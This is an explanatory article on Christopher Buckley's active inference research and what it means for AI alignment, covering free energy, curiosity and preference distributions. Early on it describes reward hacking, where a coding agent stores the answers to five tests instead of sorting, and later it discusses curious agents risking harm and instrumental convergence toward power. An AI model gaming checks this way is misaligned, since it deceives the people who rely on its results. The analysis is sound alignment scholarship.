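# Christopher Buckley's work on active inference and what it means for AI alignment

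## Buckley, active inference and the alignment problem

Christopher L. Buckley is Professor of Neural Computation at the University of Sussex. He has helped to develop active inference, a theory in which perception, learning and action all serve to raise the evidence for an agent's model of its world. The theory began in neuroscience as an account of what brains do, and Buckley and his co-authors have also used it to build artificial agents. This work bears on AI safety because those agents represent their goals as probabilities over what they will observe, whereas most trained agents have a numerical reward to maximise.

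Buckley trained in physics at Edinburgh, worked in the computer games industry for some years, and then trained in cognitive robotics at Southampton. He became a lecturer at Sussex in 2014 and a professor in 2022, according to the Buckley Lab's *the research team* page. He was also a researcher with VERSES, a company that tried to build commercial AI on active inference. VERSES AI's *Autopoietic Enactivism and the Free Energy Principle* (2024) lists him as machine learning lead. VERSES AI (2026) has since announced the end of its AI research.

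### Alignment and reward hacking

Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Much of the difficulty comes from how people tell a system what they intend. This is clearest in reinforcement learning (RL), where an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the expected sum of its rewards over time. The designer has to express everything they want from the agent through the reward.

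Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists, and rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes five tests. The agent can earn full reward by writing a program that stores the five correct answers and prints them without sorting anything. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the specified reward in ways its designers did not want. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) traces the problem to proxies. Developers use passing tests as a proxy for working code and user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, but neither measure captures everything people care about. Rogero presents evidence that more capable models still hack their rewards, and do so in more sophisticated ways.

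Active inference starts from a measure of how well an agent's model of the world fits its observations, rather than from a reward. Goals enter later, through that model.

### Beliefs, surprise and free energy

An active inference agent has a generative model, a probability distribution $p(o,x)$ over hidden states of the world $x$ and the observations $o$ they cause. For example, a lizard with its eyes shut cannot see whether it is in sun or shade, but it can feel whether its skin is warm or cool. Suppose the lizard starts with even odds of sun or shade, and expects its skin to feel warm 90% of the time in sun and 20% of the time in shade. These three probabilities fully specify its generative model.

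Now the skin feels warm. Under the model, the probability of that observation was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, of which 0.45 came from the sunny case. The probability of sun rises from 50% to 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. In this process, called Bayesian updating, the agent weights each possibility by how likely the observation was under it, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The starting belief is called the prior, and the revised belief is called the posterior.

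How far did the lizard's belief move? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}[Q\,\|\,P]=\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. From the lizard's prior to its posterior it comes to 0.22. The order matters, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense: with the two distributions swapped, the figure is 0.26.

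With two hidden states, the exact posterior takes one line of arithmetic. A robot with a camera faces so many possible arrangements of the world that the corresponding sum is hopeless. Variational inference gets round this by choosing a manageable approximate belief $Q(x)$ and adjusting it until a computable score, the variational free energy, is as low as possible. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, split the score into two parts:

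$$F=\underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(x)\,\|\,p(x)]}_{\text{complexity}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(x)}[\ln p(o\mid x)]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Complexity is the penalty for moving away from the prior. Accuracy is how well the new belief accounts for the observation. Here are three beliefs the lizard might adopt when it feels warm.

| Belief that it lies in sun | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
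| 50% (no update) | 0.00 | −0.86 | 0.86 |
| 82% (the Bayesian answer) | 0.22 | −0.38 | 0.60 |
| 100% (certainty) | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.80 |

Ignoring the evidence raises free energy by reducing accuracy, while leaping to certainty raises it by adding complexity. The Bayesian answer has the lowest free energy, 0.60, which equals the surprisal of the observation, −ln 0.55, a measure of how improbable warm skin was under the model. Free energy can never fall below surprisal, and it exceeds surprisal by exactly the KL divergence from the approximate belief to the true posterior. The lizard that doesn't update scores 0.86, and the excess of 0.26 is the divergence computed above. An agent that lowers its free energy is therefore doing approximate Bayesian inference, even if it can't compute the true posterior directly.

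So far the lizard has only revised its beliefs, but it can also move. Moving changes what it observes next, so an agent can also lower its free energy by seeking out observations that its model makes probable. Karl Friston, the University College London neuroscientist who originated the theory, built it on this symmetry between perception and action. His broader free energy principle is the proposal that self-organising systems in general behave as if they were doing this kind of inference.

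### Goals as expected observations

On its own, that gives an agent that seeks whatever is predictable. To give it a particular goal, active inference unusually writes the goal into the model as a prior belief about what the agent will observe.

The lizard needs a body temperature of about 35 °C. An engineer might give it a set point, as in a thermostat, and a rule for correcting deviations from it. In active inference, the lizard has a preference distribution $\tilde p(o)$, which assigns high probability to temperature readings near 35 °C and low probability to the rest. A reading of 28 °C is improbable under these preferences, and the lizard can make its readings probable again by crawling into the sun. For a device as simple as a thermostat, both descriptions can produce the same behaviour. In a 2019 paper, Manuel Baltieri and Buckley treat PID control, the feedback method in most industrial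 controllers, as a form of active inference with a linear generative model.

Unlike a set point, the distribution has a width, which determines how much a miss matters. If the lizard's preferences form a bell curve around 35 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, a reading of 28 °C has a log preference 24.5 lower than the ideal reading. With a standard deviation of 5 °C, the shortfall is about 1. The log preference works much like a reward, so a designer who picks the wrong width misdescribes the goal even if the centre is right.

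"Belief" is an awkward word for this. A lizard lying in the shade may predict, correctly, that its temperature will stay at 28 °C if it doesn't move, while its preference distribution puts nearly all the probability around 35 °C. If the lizard confused the two, it could satisfy its preference by concluding that it was already warm. Millidge and colleagues use the tilde to show that the agent's distribution is biased, though the variables are the same. From this biased distribution they build a second generative model, one of a future in which things go as the agent wants. The agent then plans backwards, assuming that it has reached its goals and inferring which actions would most probably have led there.

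Other methods also treat control as probabilistic inference, but they typically add a yes-or-no variable meaning "this step was optimal" and infer actions on the assumption that the answer was yes. Millidge and colleagues regard the biased generative model as unique to active inference. Since future observations are unknown, the agent has to average over the ones it predicts. The standard score for a plan, the expected free energy, includes both the information the plan should yield and its fit with the preferences.

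### Three questions for alignment

Active inference has interested some alignment researchers. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) interviewed Kulveit, who heads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, about the theory, including its treatment of preferences and of action versus perception. The theory raises three questions for alignment: how an agent balances learning against pursuing its goals, how people specify those goals, and whether people can inspect what the agent believes.

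Learning competes with goals because exploring has consequences. A lizard that knows one adequate rock can stay on it, or cross open ground to find out whether another is warmer. If it never explores, it may act on a mistaken model all its life, but if it explores too readily, it takes risks it doesn't need to take to satisfy its temperature preference. An artificial agent that explores too readily may take risks that nobody asked it to take. Mylonas and Moreno Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, give a small example of how much the choice of objective affects behaviour. In simulated worlds with uncertain food sources, their active inference agents mostly stayed around a single source, a strategy that scored well on both food and information. Agents with no preferences, built to keep as many future paths open as possible, switched between seeking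 food and exploring among the sources.

Someone still has to specify an active inference agent's goal by writing its preference distribution. If the coding agent's reward were replaced with a strong prior belief that it will observe five passed tests, the program that stores the five answers would still produce that observation. The goal is still a proxy, so any advantage must come from what probabilities can express that a numerical reward can't, or from the agent's uncertainty about what its designers want. In practice, some active inference agents also receive a reward. *AXIOM* (2025), which Buckley co-authored, describes an agent that learns simple video games. At each step, the agent receives a reward from the game alongside the image, and it learns to predict both.

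The case for inspection starts with the lizard's 82%, an explicit quantity with a fixed meaning that an outsider could read off. *AXIOM* extends the idea to pixels. Its agent divides each image into objects and explains their motion with a growing stock of simple linear patterns, such as a ball in free flight or a paddle moving left. The paper presents the resulting world model as interpretable, and a person could plausibly check such a pattern against the screen. But the agent was tested on ten purpose-built games with single-colour shapes, where a world model is easy to read, and the paper acknowledges that the team had not tried it on control tasks as complicated as those common in RL.

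### Buckley's own views

A search of Buckley's talks, interviews and institutional pages turned up no extended personal statement on AI risk. In one line on the University of Sussex's *People* page, he places his interests "at the intersection between neuroscience and embodied artificial intelligence". He names active inference, control theory and machine learning, and doesn't mention safety. Some colleagues on the same page list ethical or safe AI among their interests.

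The longest recorded conversation is a 2023 podcast episode with Friston and Maxwell Ramstead, then director of research at VERSES. It lasts just over an hour and a half and is about enactivism, a school of cognitive science that stresses bodily engagement with the world and distrusts descriptions of the mind as an information processor. According to Metacast's *Autopoitic Enactivism and the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Buckley came to the free energy principle from robotics as a sceptic and ended up convinced that it was the right framework. The episode's description and list of topics do not mention AI risk.

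Buckley argued for an intentional stance, the view that people should speak of a system's goals and intentions if doing so helps to explain how the system behaves. In his account, goals emerge from beliefs about the path a system's dynamics will take. He seems not to have connected this to alignment, but it implies that there is no fact about what an artificial agent "really" wants beyond the description that best explains its behaviour. This is in some tension with the hope of reading an agent's goals from a labelled distribution inside it, since a system could behave as if it had goals that appear nowhere in its code.

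Almost all of Buckley's written work is co-authored. The bibliography page *Christopher L. Buckley* lists at least 79 of his papers from 2005 to 2025. Two of them, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) and *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), deal with training language models and so are closer to mainstream alignment research than most of his work. The broadest claims about safe and transparent AI published under his name are in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper by Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022). He is the fifth of its twenty authors, so there is little basis for reading any particular sentence as his personal opinion.

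While still a senior lecturer, Buckley gave a talk on how agents should learn. His abstract, on the University of Edinburgh's *Keynote Speakers* page, describes a trap that he and his collaborators call a "bad-bootstrap". An agent that has just begun to learn has little data, so its model overfits and it misjudges what its actions will do. If it then uses that model to pursue its goals, it collects a skewed sample of experience, which makes the model worse, and the cycle repeats. Agents driven only by curiosity avoid the trap, but they build large models of everything and use their data inefficiently. Buckley reports that combining curiosity with goal-seeking avoided the trap and produced compact models fitted to what the agent needed to do.

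He adds that such models support good behaviour partly because they don't represent the world accurately. This is a sensible simplification for an animal, but it limits what a person could learn by inspecting an agent's model. They would find what the agent needed in order to act, and perhaps little about the side effects they were worried about.

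## How the agents balance exploration and goals

An active inference agent favours the plans with the lowest expected free energy (EFE). For a plan that will produce some observation $o$, and so tell the agent something about a hidden state $x$, the score is

$$G=\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}[\ln \tilde p(o)]}_{\text{expected shortfall}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}[Q(x\mid o)\,\|\,Q(x)]\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}$$

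To calculate the first term, the agent predicts without bias what it might observe if it follows the plan, then averages the negative log preferences of those possible observations. The second term is how far the agent expects its beliefs to move. The lizard's belief moves by 0.22 if its skin feels warm, as before, and by 0.34 if it feels cool, so checking its skin has an expected information gain of 0.28. This gain is subtracted, so a plan can make up for a poor expected outcome if the agent expects to learn from it. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), a recent statement of the theory, keeps the same two terms.

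Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. It knows that lever A pays 60% of the time. Lever B either always pays or never pays, and the agent gives these even odds. Its preference distribution puts 0.7 on a payout and 0.3 on no payout. Then

$$G(A)=-(0.6\ln 0.7+0.4\ln 0.3)-0=0.70$$

$$G(B)=-(0.5\ln 0.7+0.5\ln 0.3)-\ln 2=0.78-0.69=0.09$$

A has the smaller shortfall, but a single pull of B shows conclusively whether B pays, and that information is worth ln 2, or 0.69, so the agent tries B. An agent that only wants the most payouts from one pull picks A.

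After that pull, the agent has nothing left to learn about B. If B gave a reward, its score is now 0.36 and the agent stays with it. If it didn't, its score is 1.20 and the agent switches to A. Because the scores depend on what the agent knows at the time, an agent can't learn a fixed mapping from observations to EFE, according to *Active inference and artificial reasoning*.

The comparison with reward slightly understates how much reward maximisers explore. A reward maximiser that has two pulls and plans ahead will also start with B, because doing so gives an expected 1.3 payouts, against 1.2 from pulling A twice. The agents differ on the last pull, when the information can't improve a later decision. The EFE agent still pulls B, because its score counts information as valuable in itself.

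How much the agent will give up for information depends on how strong its preferences are. B's shortfall exceeds A's by a tenth of the log of the preference ratio, so the agent switches from B to A once it prefers a payout by more than 1,024 to 1. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, note that most reinforcement learning methods need an extra parameter to weigh curiosity against reward, while active inference does not, though they concede that the precision of the agent's priors "plays an analogous role". In the lever example, the designer sets that balance by choosing the preference strength, perhaps without realising it.

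Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, put the parameter back as a coefficient on information gain. With a coefficient of one half, the levers flip at 32 to 1. Li and colleagues also prove that, with enough curiosity, the beliefs of an agent that minimises EFE converge on the truth and its cumulative regret, the total it loses by not choosing the best action each time, stays bounded. This is the first performance guarantee for such agents. Too little curiosity can leave the agent stuck on a mediocre option, while too much makes it explore needlessly. The amount needed depends partly on the agent's initial uncertainty, so someone still has to tune the coefficient.

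### Where the curiosity comes from

The usual case for EFE runs as follows. An agent that minimises free energy now should choose plans that minimise it in the future, and EFE is free energy in the future, so curiosity follows from the free energy principle. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues show that the second step fails. They carry the variational free energy forward in time, averaging over the observations the agent predicts, and call the result the free energy of the future (FEF):

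$$\text{FEF}=\mathbb{E}[\ln Q(x\mid o)-\ln\tilde p(o,x)]$$

$$\text{EFE}=\mathbb{E}[\ln Q(x)-\ln\tilde p(o,x)]$$

The formulas for the free energy of the future (FEF) and expected free energy (EFE) differ only in their first terms. FEF uses the belief the agent will hold after observing, while EFE uses the belief it holds beforehand. As a result, EFE equals FEF minus the expected information gain, and agents that minimise EFE are curious because that term is part of its definition. FEF extends ordinary free energy into the future, where the complexity penalty falls on learning, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent minimising FEF would explore as little as possible.

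"As little as possible" is slightly too strong for the levers. There, the penalty on learning cancels against the accuracy term and FEF comes to the plain shortfalls, 0.70 for A and 0.78 for B. The agent is indifferent to information and picks A. Either way, the principle alone doesn't produce curiosity. Schneider, in a thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, also doubts that active inference explains curiosity, while finding that an information-seeking objective helps when rewards are rare. (Anyone working from *Whence* should add a minus sign to its formula for choosing plans, which as printed makes the plans with the highest EFE the most probable.)

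Millidge and colleagues then propose replacing EFE with the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), the KL divergence from the future the agent predicts to the future it prefers. An unbiased model supplies the predictions, and a biased copy supplies the preferences. FEEF keeps the information gain term but subtracts from the shortfall the noise that would remain in the observations even if the agent knew the hidden state. Once an observation has arrived, FEEF reduces to ordinary free energy, so the agent can perceive and plan with one quantity, which it can't do with EFE.

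Two more levers help to show the effect. The agent knows that C pays half the time and that D always pays.

| Lever | Expected shortfall | Information gain | EFE | FEEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pays 60% of the time | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| B: always or never pays | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C: pays 50% of the time | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| D: always pays | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

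The FEEF agent picks A over B because FEEF, unlike EFE, doesn't penalize A's noise. The EFE agent makes the opposite choice, although the paper presents FEEF as more or less a plug-in replacement for EFE. C ties with B under FEEF, even though the agent can learn nothing from C. When the agent's inference is exact, FEEF depends only on how often the agent expects a payout, which is half the time for both levers. D ranks last because the agent wants payouts 70% of the time and D pays out more often than that. The EFE agent also behaves oddly, passing up D's certain payout to learn about B unless it prefers a payout by more than 4 to 1.

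### Matching and maximising

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, turn this contrast into a general one. An agent could pursue a preference distribution in two ways:

$$\text{Evidence:}\quad \max_a\ \mathbb{E}_{p(o\mid a)}[\ln\tilde p(o)]$$

$$\text{Divergence:}\quad \min_a\ D_{KL}[p(o\mid a)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)]$$

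The evidence objective corresponds to maximising reward if preferences are proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward (the paper prints $e^{-r}$, which would make the worst outcomes the most preferred). The divergence objective equals the evidence objective plus a bonus for the entropy (spread) of the agent's predicted observations. The paper describes this as keeping the future "as broad as possible" while the agent attains its goals.

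The entropy, or spread, of an agent's predicted observations equals the information gain plus the noise that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. An agent that seeks high entropy therefore seeks information, but it will accept noise instead, which is why C tied with B. Whether a divergence agent learns anything useful depends on whether its environment offers easier ways to get varied observations.

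The paper illustrates the contrast with a simulation. The preference distribution has two humps, one centred on 1 with variance 1 and the other centred on 4 with variance 0.4. The program adjusts a predicted distribution, also made of two bell curves, to suit each objective. Under the evidence objective, the prediction narrows to a sharp spike at the highest point of the preferences. Under the divergence objective, it matches both humps almost exactly. The simulation demonstrates this matching, but no agent acts or learns in it, so the paper's support for exploration comes from the algebra.

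The paper also applies the idea to probability matching, a puzzling pattern in how people choose. Offered one option that pays out 90% of the time and another that pays out 10% of the time, people often choose the worse option about a tenth of the time, though they would earn more by always choosing the better one. According to the paper, minimising a divergence produces exactly this behaviour, and the extra exploration may be useful in changing environments. But the explanation works only if the agent has the right preferences. An agent that cares only about whether it gets a payout picks the better option nine times in ten if it wants payouts 82% of the time, but always picks it if it wants payouts 90% of the time or more.

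Expected free energy (EFE) belongs to neither class, and bounds each objective only under certain conditions. The authors expect an EFE agent to converge on the evidence objective as it runs out of things to learn, at least in a world without randomness. A fully informed EFE agent is then a reward maximiser whose reward is the log preference. Any effect of curiosity on safety is therefore mostly limited to the period when the agent is still learning.

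### Planning as inference in 2026

In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) show how an agent can be curious while minimising ordinary free energy. They add extra factors, called epistemic priors, to the agent's model. These favour plans that keep the agent's future states varied, states that give clear observations, and observations that teach the agent about its model's parameters. Minimising free energy on the enlarged model then amounts to minimising the average EFE of the plans plus a complexity term, which makes planning the same kind of computation as perception. This doesn't overturn the 2020 result, because they chose the epistemic priors to produce EFE and so still had to add the curiosity themselves.

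They tested the idea in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of two arms and a cue that reveals which. With epistemic priors, the agent visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. Two versions without these priors never visited the cue and succeeded 48% and 52% of the time, no better than guessing. A reward maximiser that could plan to look at the cue and then go where it points would visit the cue too, but the comparison didn't include one.

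A second maze requires that kind of conditional planning. Visiting the cue again reveals the goal, but then moves the agent to a random location, so the agent can't choose its next move in advance. Reaching the goal earns 1, a safe exit earns 0.33, and ending in the wrong place loses up to 1.

| Planner | Visited cue | Reached goal | Took safe exit | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
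| Sophisticated Inference | 100% | 94% | 6% | 0.96 |
| Standard EFE planning | 66% | 61% | 21% | 0.56 |
| No epistemic priors, corrected for chance | 0% | 17% | 64% | 0.18 |
| No epistemic priors | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.33 |

Standard EFE planning scores fixed sequences of actions, so it undervalues a cue whose use depends on where the agent lands. Sophisticated Inference, an earlier variant, searches a tree of possible observations and plans a response to each. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) argue that an agent needs both a reason to seek information and a plan that can change with what it finds, rather than the tree itself. Standard EFE planning, which provides only the reason to seek information, ended with a penalty in 18% of episodes.

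In a third test, the agent had to find a key in a grid world with a locked door while seeing only the squares around it. The planner with epistemic priors succeeded 89% of the time, and so did the planner without them when it had the correction for chance. The epistemic priors didn't help because the key and door came into view anyway as the agent moved around.

### Early trials against reinforcement learning

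Buckley and his colleagues had tried FEEF on harder control problems six years earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge et al., 2020). They treated reward as an observation with a preferred distribution. Their agent could see the true state of its environment, so it explored only to learn how the environment worked. It learned a model, searched for the plan with the lowest FEEF, took that plan's first action and then planned again.

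The experiments used four simulated environments. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, and receives no reward until it reaches the goal. The FEEF agent performed optimally after a single trial and visited nearly every combination of position and speed. The same algorithm without information gain stayed in the region that random actions could reach, and a third agent, which sought transitions where its model's predictions were uncertain, also did poorly on average. In Cup Catch, all three learned in about 20 episodes, probably because random movements reach the goal often enough. In Half Cheetah, where a two-legged simulated robot receives steady reward for running or flipping, the FEEF agent did substantially better than soft actor-critic, then a leading reinforcement learning method, had done after 100 episodes. In Ant Maze, which has no reward, the FEEF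 agent covered much more of the maze than an agent moving at random.

Mountain Car gives the best evidence that curiosity helps, because one baseline is the FEEF agent without curiosity. Half Cheetah gives weaker evidence because the baseline there, soft actor-critic, learns no model of its environment, and methods that plan with a learned model usually need fewer episodes whether they are curious or not. The results average five random seeds, or four for Ant Maze, which is few for reinforcement learning. The paper's equation 4 has both signs reversed, so an agent built from it would avoid information and seek outcomes unlike those it prefers, but the derivation in the appendix is correct.

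Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) write in *Distributional Active Inference* that active inference has brought no major practical gains to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning, and that attempts to apply it have largely rederived exploration methods the field already had. Their own algorithm ranked better for learning speed on seven soft-robot tasks, with an average rank of 1.5 against 2.0 for the same method without the active inference component. But they derive the objective differently, with no information gain term, so the improvement is not evidence for the kind of curiosity that EFE describes.

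### Is a curious agent safer?

The agent that visits the cue before choosing an arm does what a cautious person would want, because it resolves an important uncertainty before committing itself. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) bases a safety argument on this tendency. It describes the drive to minimise surprise as a "natural" form of risk aversion, and contrasts active inference's principled curiosity with the reward hacking and unsafe exploration of reinforcement learning agents.

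Minimising surprise conflicts with seeking information, because the first keeps an agent close to what it already predicts and the second rewards it for actions that will change its beliefs. The information-gain term in expected free energy (EFE) also doesn't distinguish reading a gauge from opening a valve to see what happens. If both would answer the same question, they get the same information gain, and only the agent's preferences can favour one over the other.

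The agent's preferences can do much to limit risky exploration, because the answer to a yes-or-no question is worth at most 0.69, while the penalty for a bad outcome has no upper limit. If a designer gives a broken machine a preference probability of one in a billion, the penalty for breaking it is about 20.7. Other things equal, the agent will then run an experiment that settles one even-odds question if it puts the chance of breaking the machine below about 3%. To settle ten such questions it would accept a risk of about one in three, and to settle thirty it would knowingly break the machine. Setting the preference probability to zero doesn't solve this, because every plan with any chance of a breakage would then score infinitely badly. Preferences also don't prevent harms the agent fails to foresee, which are most likely when its model is poor and its curiosity is strongest.

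In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter prove a more general result about agents that explore enough to become optimal eventually in any environment. Under a mild assumption about rewards, such an agent eventually makes every conceivable event, including its own destruction, either happen or become inaccessible. The theorem doesn't automatically cover EFE agents, whose curiosity fades as their beliefs settle and who may stop exploring too early to become optimal. It is still a reason to be careful with guarantees like the one from Li and colleagues, which builds on Bayesian optimisation. In that setting, a bad trial normally does no harm beyond its own poor result, and the agent can try again. Elsewhere, an agent with enough curiosity to guarantee learning may cause an accident it can't undo.

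The most optimistic view, Elon Musk's, comes from outside active inference. Fortune (2023) reported his theory that a maximally curious AI is probably the safest kind, because a superintelligence would find a world with humans more interesting than one without them. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Scott Alexander replies that the plan wouldn't work and that, if it did, the result would be bad for humanity. Information gain, at least, gives Musk's theory little support, because it shrinks as the agent learns. The agent would be interested in people only until it could predict them, and until then it would have a reason to experiment on them.

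The divergence objective raises a separate worry. Many alignment researchers expect agents with very different goals to seek resources and control because these help with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The Alignment Forum post *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence* describes agents that avoid surprise by predicting well or by placing themselves in a predictable environment that suits them. Millidge and colleagues (2021) likewise find that a divergence objective contains a form of empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions determine its future. They say this encourages agents to keep their options open. A reward maximiser values options only for the reward they can bring, whereas a divergence agent's objective favours them directly.

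However, an agent can have a broad future without having power. For example, an agent watching static on a screen has a very broad future but controls nothing. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues that motivation in living things is maximising entropy within constraints. The paper applies this claim to physical bodies as well as objective functions, so writing the formula into software wouldn't be enough.

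Matching can also moderate an agent. The FEEF agent whose preferred payout rate was 70% ranked last the lever that always paid out, so it would have no reason to take over the machine and force it to pay every time. This restraint disappears as the preferences narrow to a single outcome, because the divergence and evidence objectives then become identical. A designer who insists on near-certain success therefore gets a maximiser again.

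## Whether preferences written as probabilities make goals easier to specify

A designer who has a reward function can turn it into a preference distribution, and the other way round:

$$\tilde p(o)=\frac{e^{r(o)}}{Z},\qquad \ln\tilde p(o)=r(o)-\ln Z$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of $e^{r(o)}$ over all possible observations, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The log preference is therefore the reward minus a constant. The constant shifts the scores of all plans of the same length equally, so it doesn't affect which of them scores highest. The agent in the lever example, whose preferences give a payout probability 0.7 and no payout 0.3, acts as if the reward for a payout were 0.85 higher than the reward for no payout.

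The scale of the rewards matters more than in reinforcement learning. Multiplying every reward by ten makes no difference to an agent that only maximises reward, but it raises the lever agent's preference for a payout from 7:3 to about 4,800:1, past the point where the agent stops exploring lever B. Some rewards also have no equivalent distribution. If a robot earns a point for every metre it travels, with no upper limit, $Z$ is infinite, and the designer has to cap the distance or make very long journeys less desirable. This rules out unlimited goals, although a high cap changes little.

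### What the probabilities add

Tschantz and colleagues expect probabilities to give designers more flexibility, because a distribution can describe goals that don't reduce to a single number or for which more isn't always better. They also point out that an agent can learn a distribution by Bayesian updating.

Probabilities may be a more convenient notation than rewards for some goals, but they don't express anything that rewards can't. Suppose a robot should keep its battery near 80% but can also sleep safely at 20%. Its designer can write a probability distribution with a high peak at 80% and a lower one at 20%, which captures both preferences and their relative strength. By the formula above, a reward function with two peaks describes the same preferences. A designer could also make the agent that Tschantz and colleagues built prefer a reward of 10 to a reward of 20. A reinforcement learning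 agent maximizes its reward, but its designer can create the same preference by passing the score through a function that peaks at 10 before the agent receives it.

Designers might also want an agent that settles for a good enough result. A flat-topped distribution that rates every battery level between 60% and 90% equally gives the robot no reason to aim for the top of the range, and a flat-topped reward has the same effect. With either one, a maximiser may still put great effort into raising its chance of staying in range from 99.9% to 99.99%. The divergence objective that Millidge and colleagues describe would restrain the agent, as in the example of the lever that always paid, but the designer would have to decide in advance how often the agent should fail.

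Learning preferences looks like the most useful of these advantages for alignment, because an agent could start out unsure what people want. For example, a household robot might have to find out whether its owner prefers 20 °C or 23 °C. It starts with one imaginary vote for each temperature and adds a vote for whichever one the owner sets on the thermostat. After the owner chooses 20 °C eight times and 23 °C twice, the robot gives 20 °C a probability of 9/12, or 75%. The number of votes also shows how sure the robot is, because a tally of 900 to 300 gives the same 75% but takes far more evidence to change.

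The votes measure how often the owner chooses a temperature, not how much they care about it. If the owner's only two votes for 23 °C came when a sick relative was visiting, those two may matter most. The source of the votes matters too, because a robot that counts every temperature it encounters will come to prefer whatever it is used to. Reinforcement learning methods that infer a reward from people's choices face the same difficulty.

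### Soft, hard and shaped goals

Most active inference agents can't learn their preferences, so someone has to write them in advance. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) write in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to do this. Their paper compares four ways of writing one simple goal.

Torresan and colleagues trained agents to get from the top-left square of a 3 × 3 grid to the bottom-right square in four moves. Each agent can see which square it is in, but has to learn where each move leads. Of the 256 possible plans, six succeed. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft preference spreads it out, with more on squares nearer the target. Some agents also had a different target for each step, marking out a route to the goal, which the researchers call goal shaping. They trained ten agents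 of each kind for 200 episodes.

| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with a target for each step | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft, with a target for each step | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
| Soft, final goal only | At least 60% of agents succeeded in most episodes; 15% of time spent at the goal |
| Hard, final goal only | At least 60% of agents succeeded in most episodes; 14.2% of time spent at the goal |

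An agent can be at the goal for at most one of an episode's five steps, so the last two figures imply success in about 75% and 71% of episodes. With ten agents of each kind, that gap is too small to show that soft goals work better.

The agents with hard, shaped goals did best because the designer had already solved the maze for them. They also learned less about the maze because they kept to one route, while the agents with only a final goal found all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the second group might cope better if something blocked a route, but they didn't test this.

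The agents with only a final goal also developed a fault that a designer could easily miss. They came to rate some failing plans above successful ones, and their performance dropped sharply around episode 50. This happened because the score can favour plans whose outcomes the agent can't predict. For example, a hard preference might put 0.92 on the goal and 0.01 on each of the other eight squares. At each step, the agent measures the KL divergence from its predicted location to this distribution, and it prefers plans with a lower total. A familiar route that passes through three wrong squares adds 4.6 for each, then 0.1 for reaching the goal, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has no idea where another plan leads, it gives every square a probability of 1/9. The divergence is then only 1.9 per step, or 7.6 over four steps, so the agent prefers the unfamiliar plan.

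An agent that only maximised its average log preference would take the familiar route, because that route's penalty would be 13.9, against 16.4 for the other. The active inference agent differs because it also values uncertainty about where it will end up. Softer preferences reduce this problem. The agents in the experiment also usually reached the goal anyway, because they chose each move by its total support across all plans instead of following the single best plan. Still, a designer could write down exactly the right goal and get an agent that favours a plan because it can't predict where the plan leads.

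Torresan and colleagues conclude that choosing a preference distribution is effectively designing a reward function. Soft goals correspond to frequent rewards and hard goals to rare ones. Goal shaping corresponds to reward shaping, in which a designer adds intermediate rewards to guide learning. Their experiment supports this, but it uses a 3 × 3 grid in which success is easy to define, so it can't show how hard it is to write preferences when people struggle to say what they want.

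### The case that no reward layer is needed

De Vries (2026) takes the contrary view in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*. He argues that a reinforcement learning engineer has to find a reward that produces the right behaviour in every condition a robot might meet, which is notoriously difficult. An active inference agent always minimises the same quantity, free energy. Its goals are encoded in a preference model, which is part of its generative model and has parameters the agent can learn, so the engineer doesn't have to design a separate reward.

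But reinforcement learning also has a fixed objective, the expected sum of rewards, and the designer supplies the rewards. The preference model plays the same part in free energy. Later in the paper, de Vries acknowledges his assumption that the practitioner specifies this model. In his example of a robot football team, the players' preferred states include a scoring position, recovery of the ball and defensive cover. Somebody has to decide how much a scoring position is worth when taking it leaves the defence exposed. De Vries offers no benchmark comparisons, so there is no evidence yet that engineers find this easier than writing a reward.

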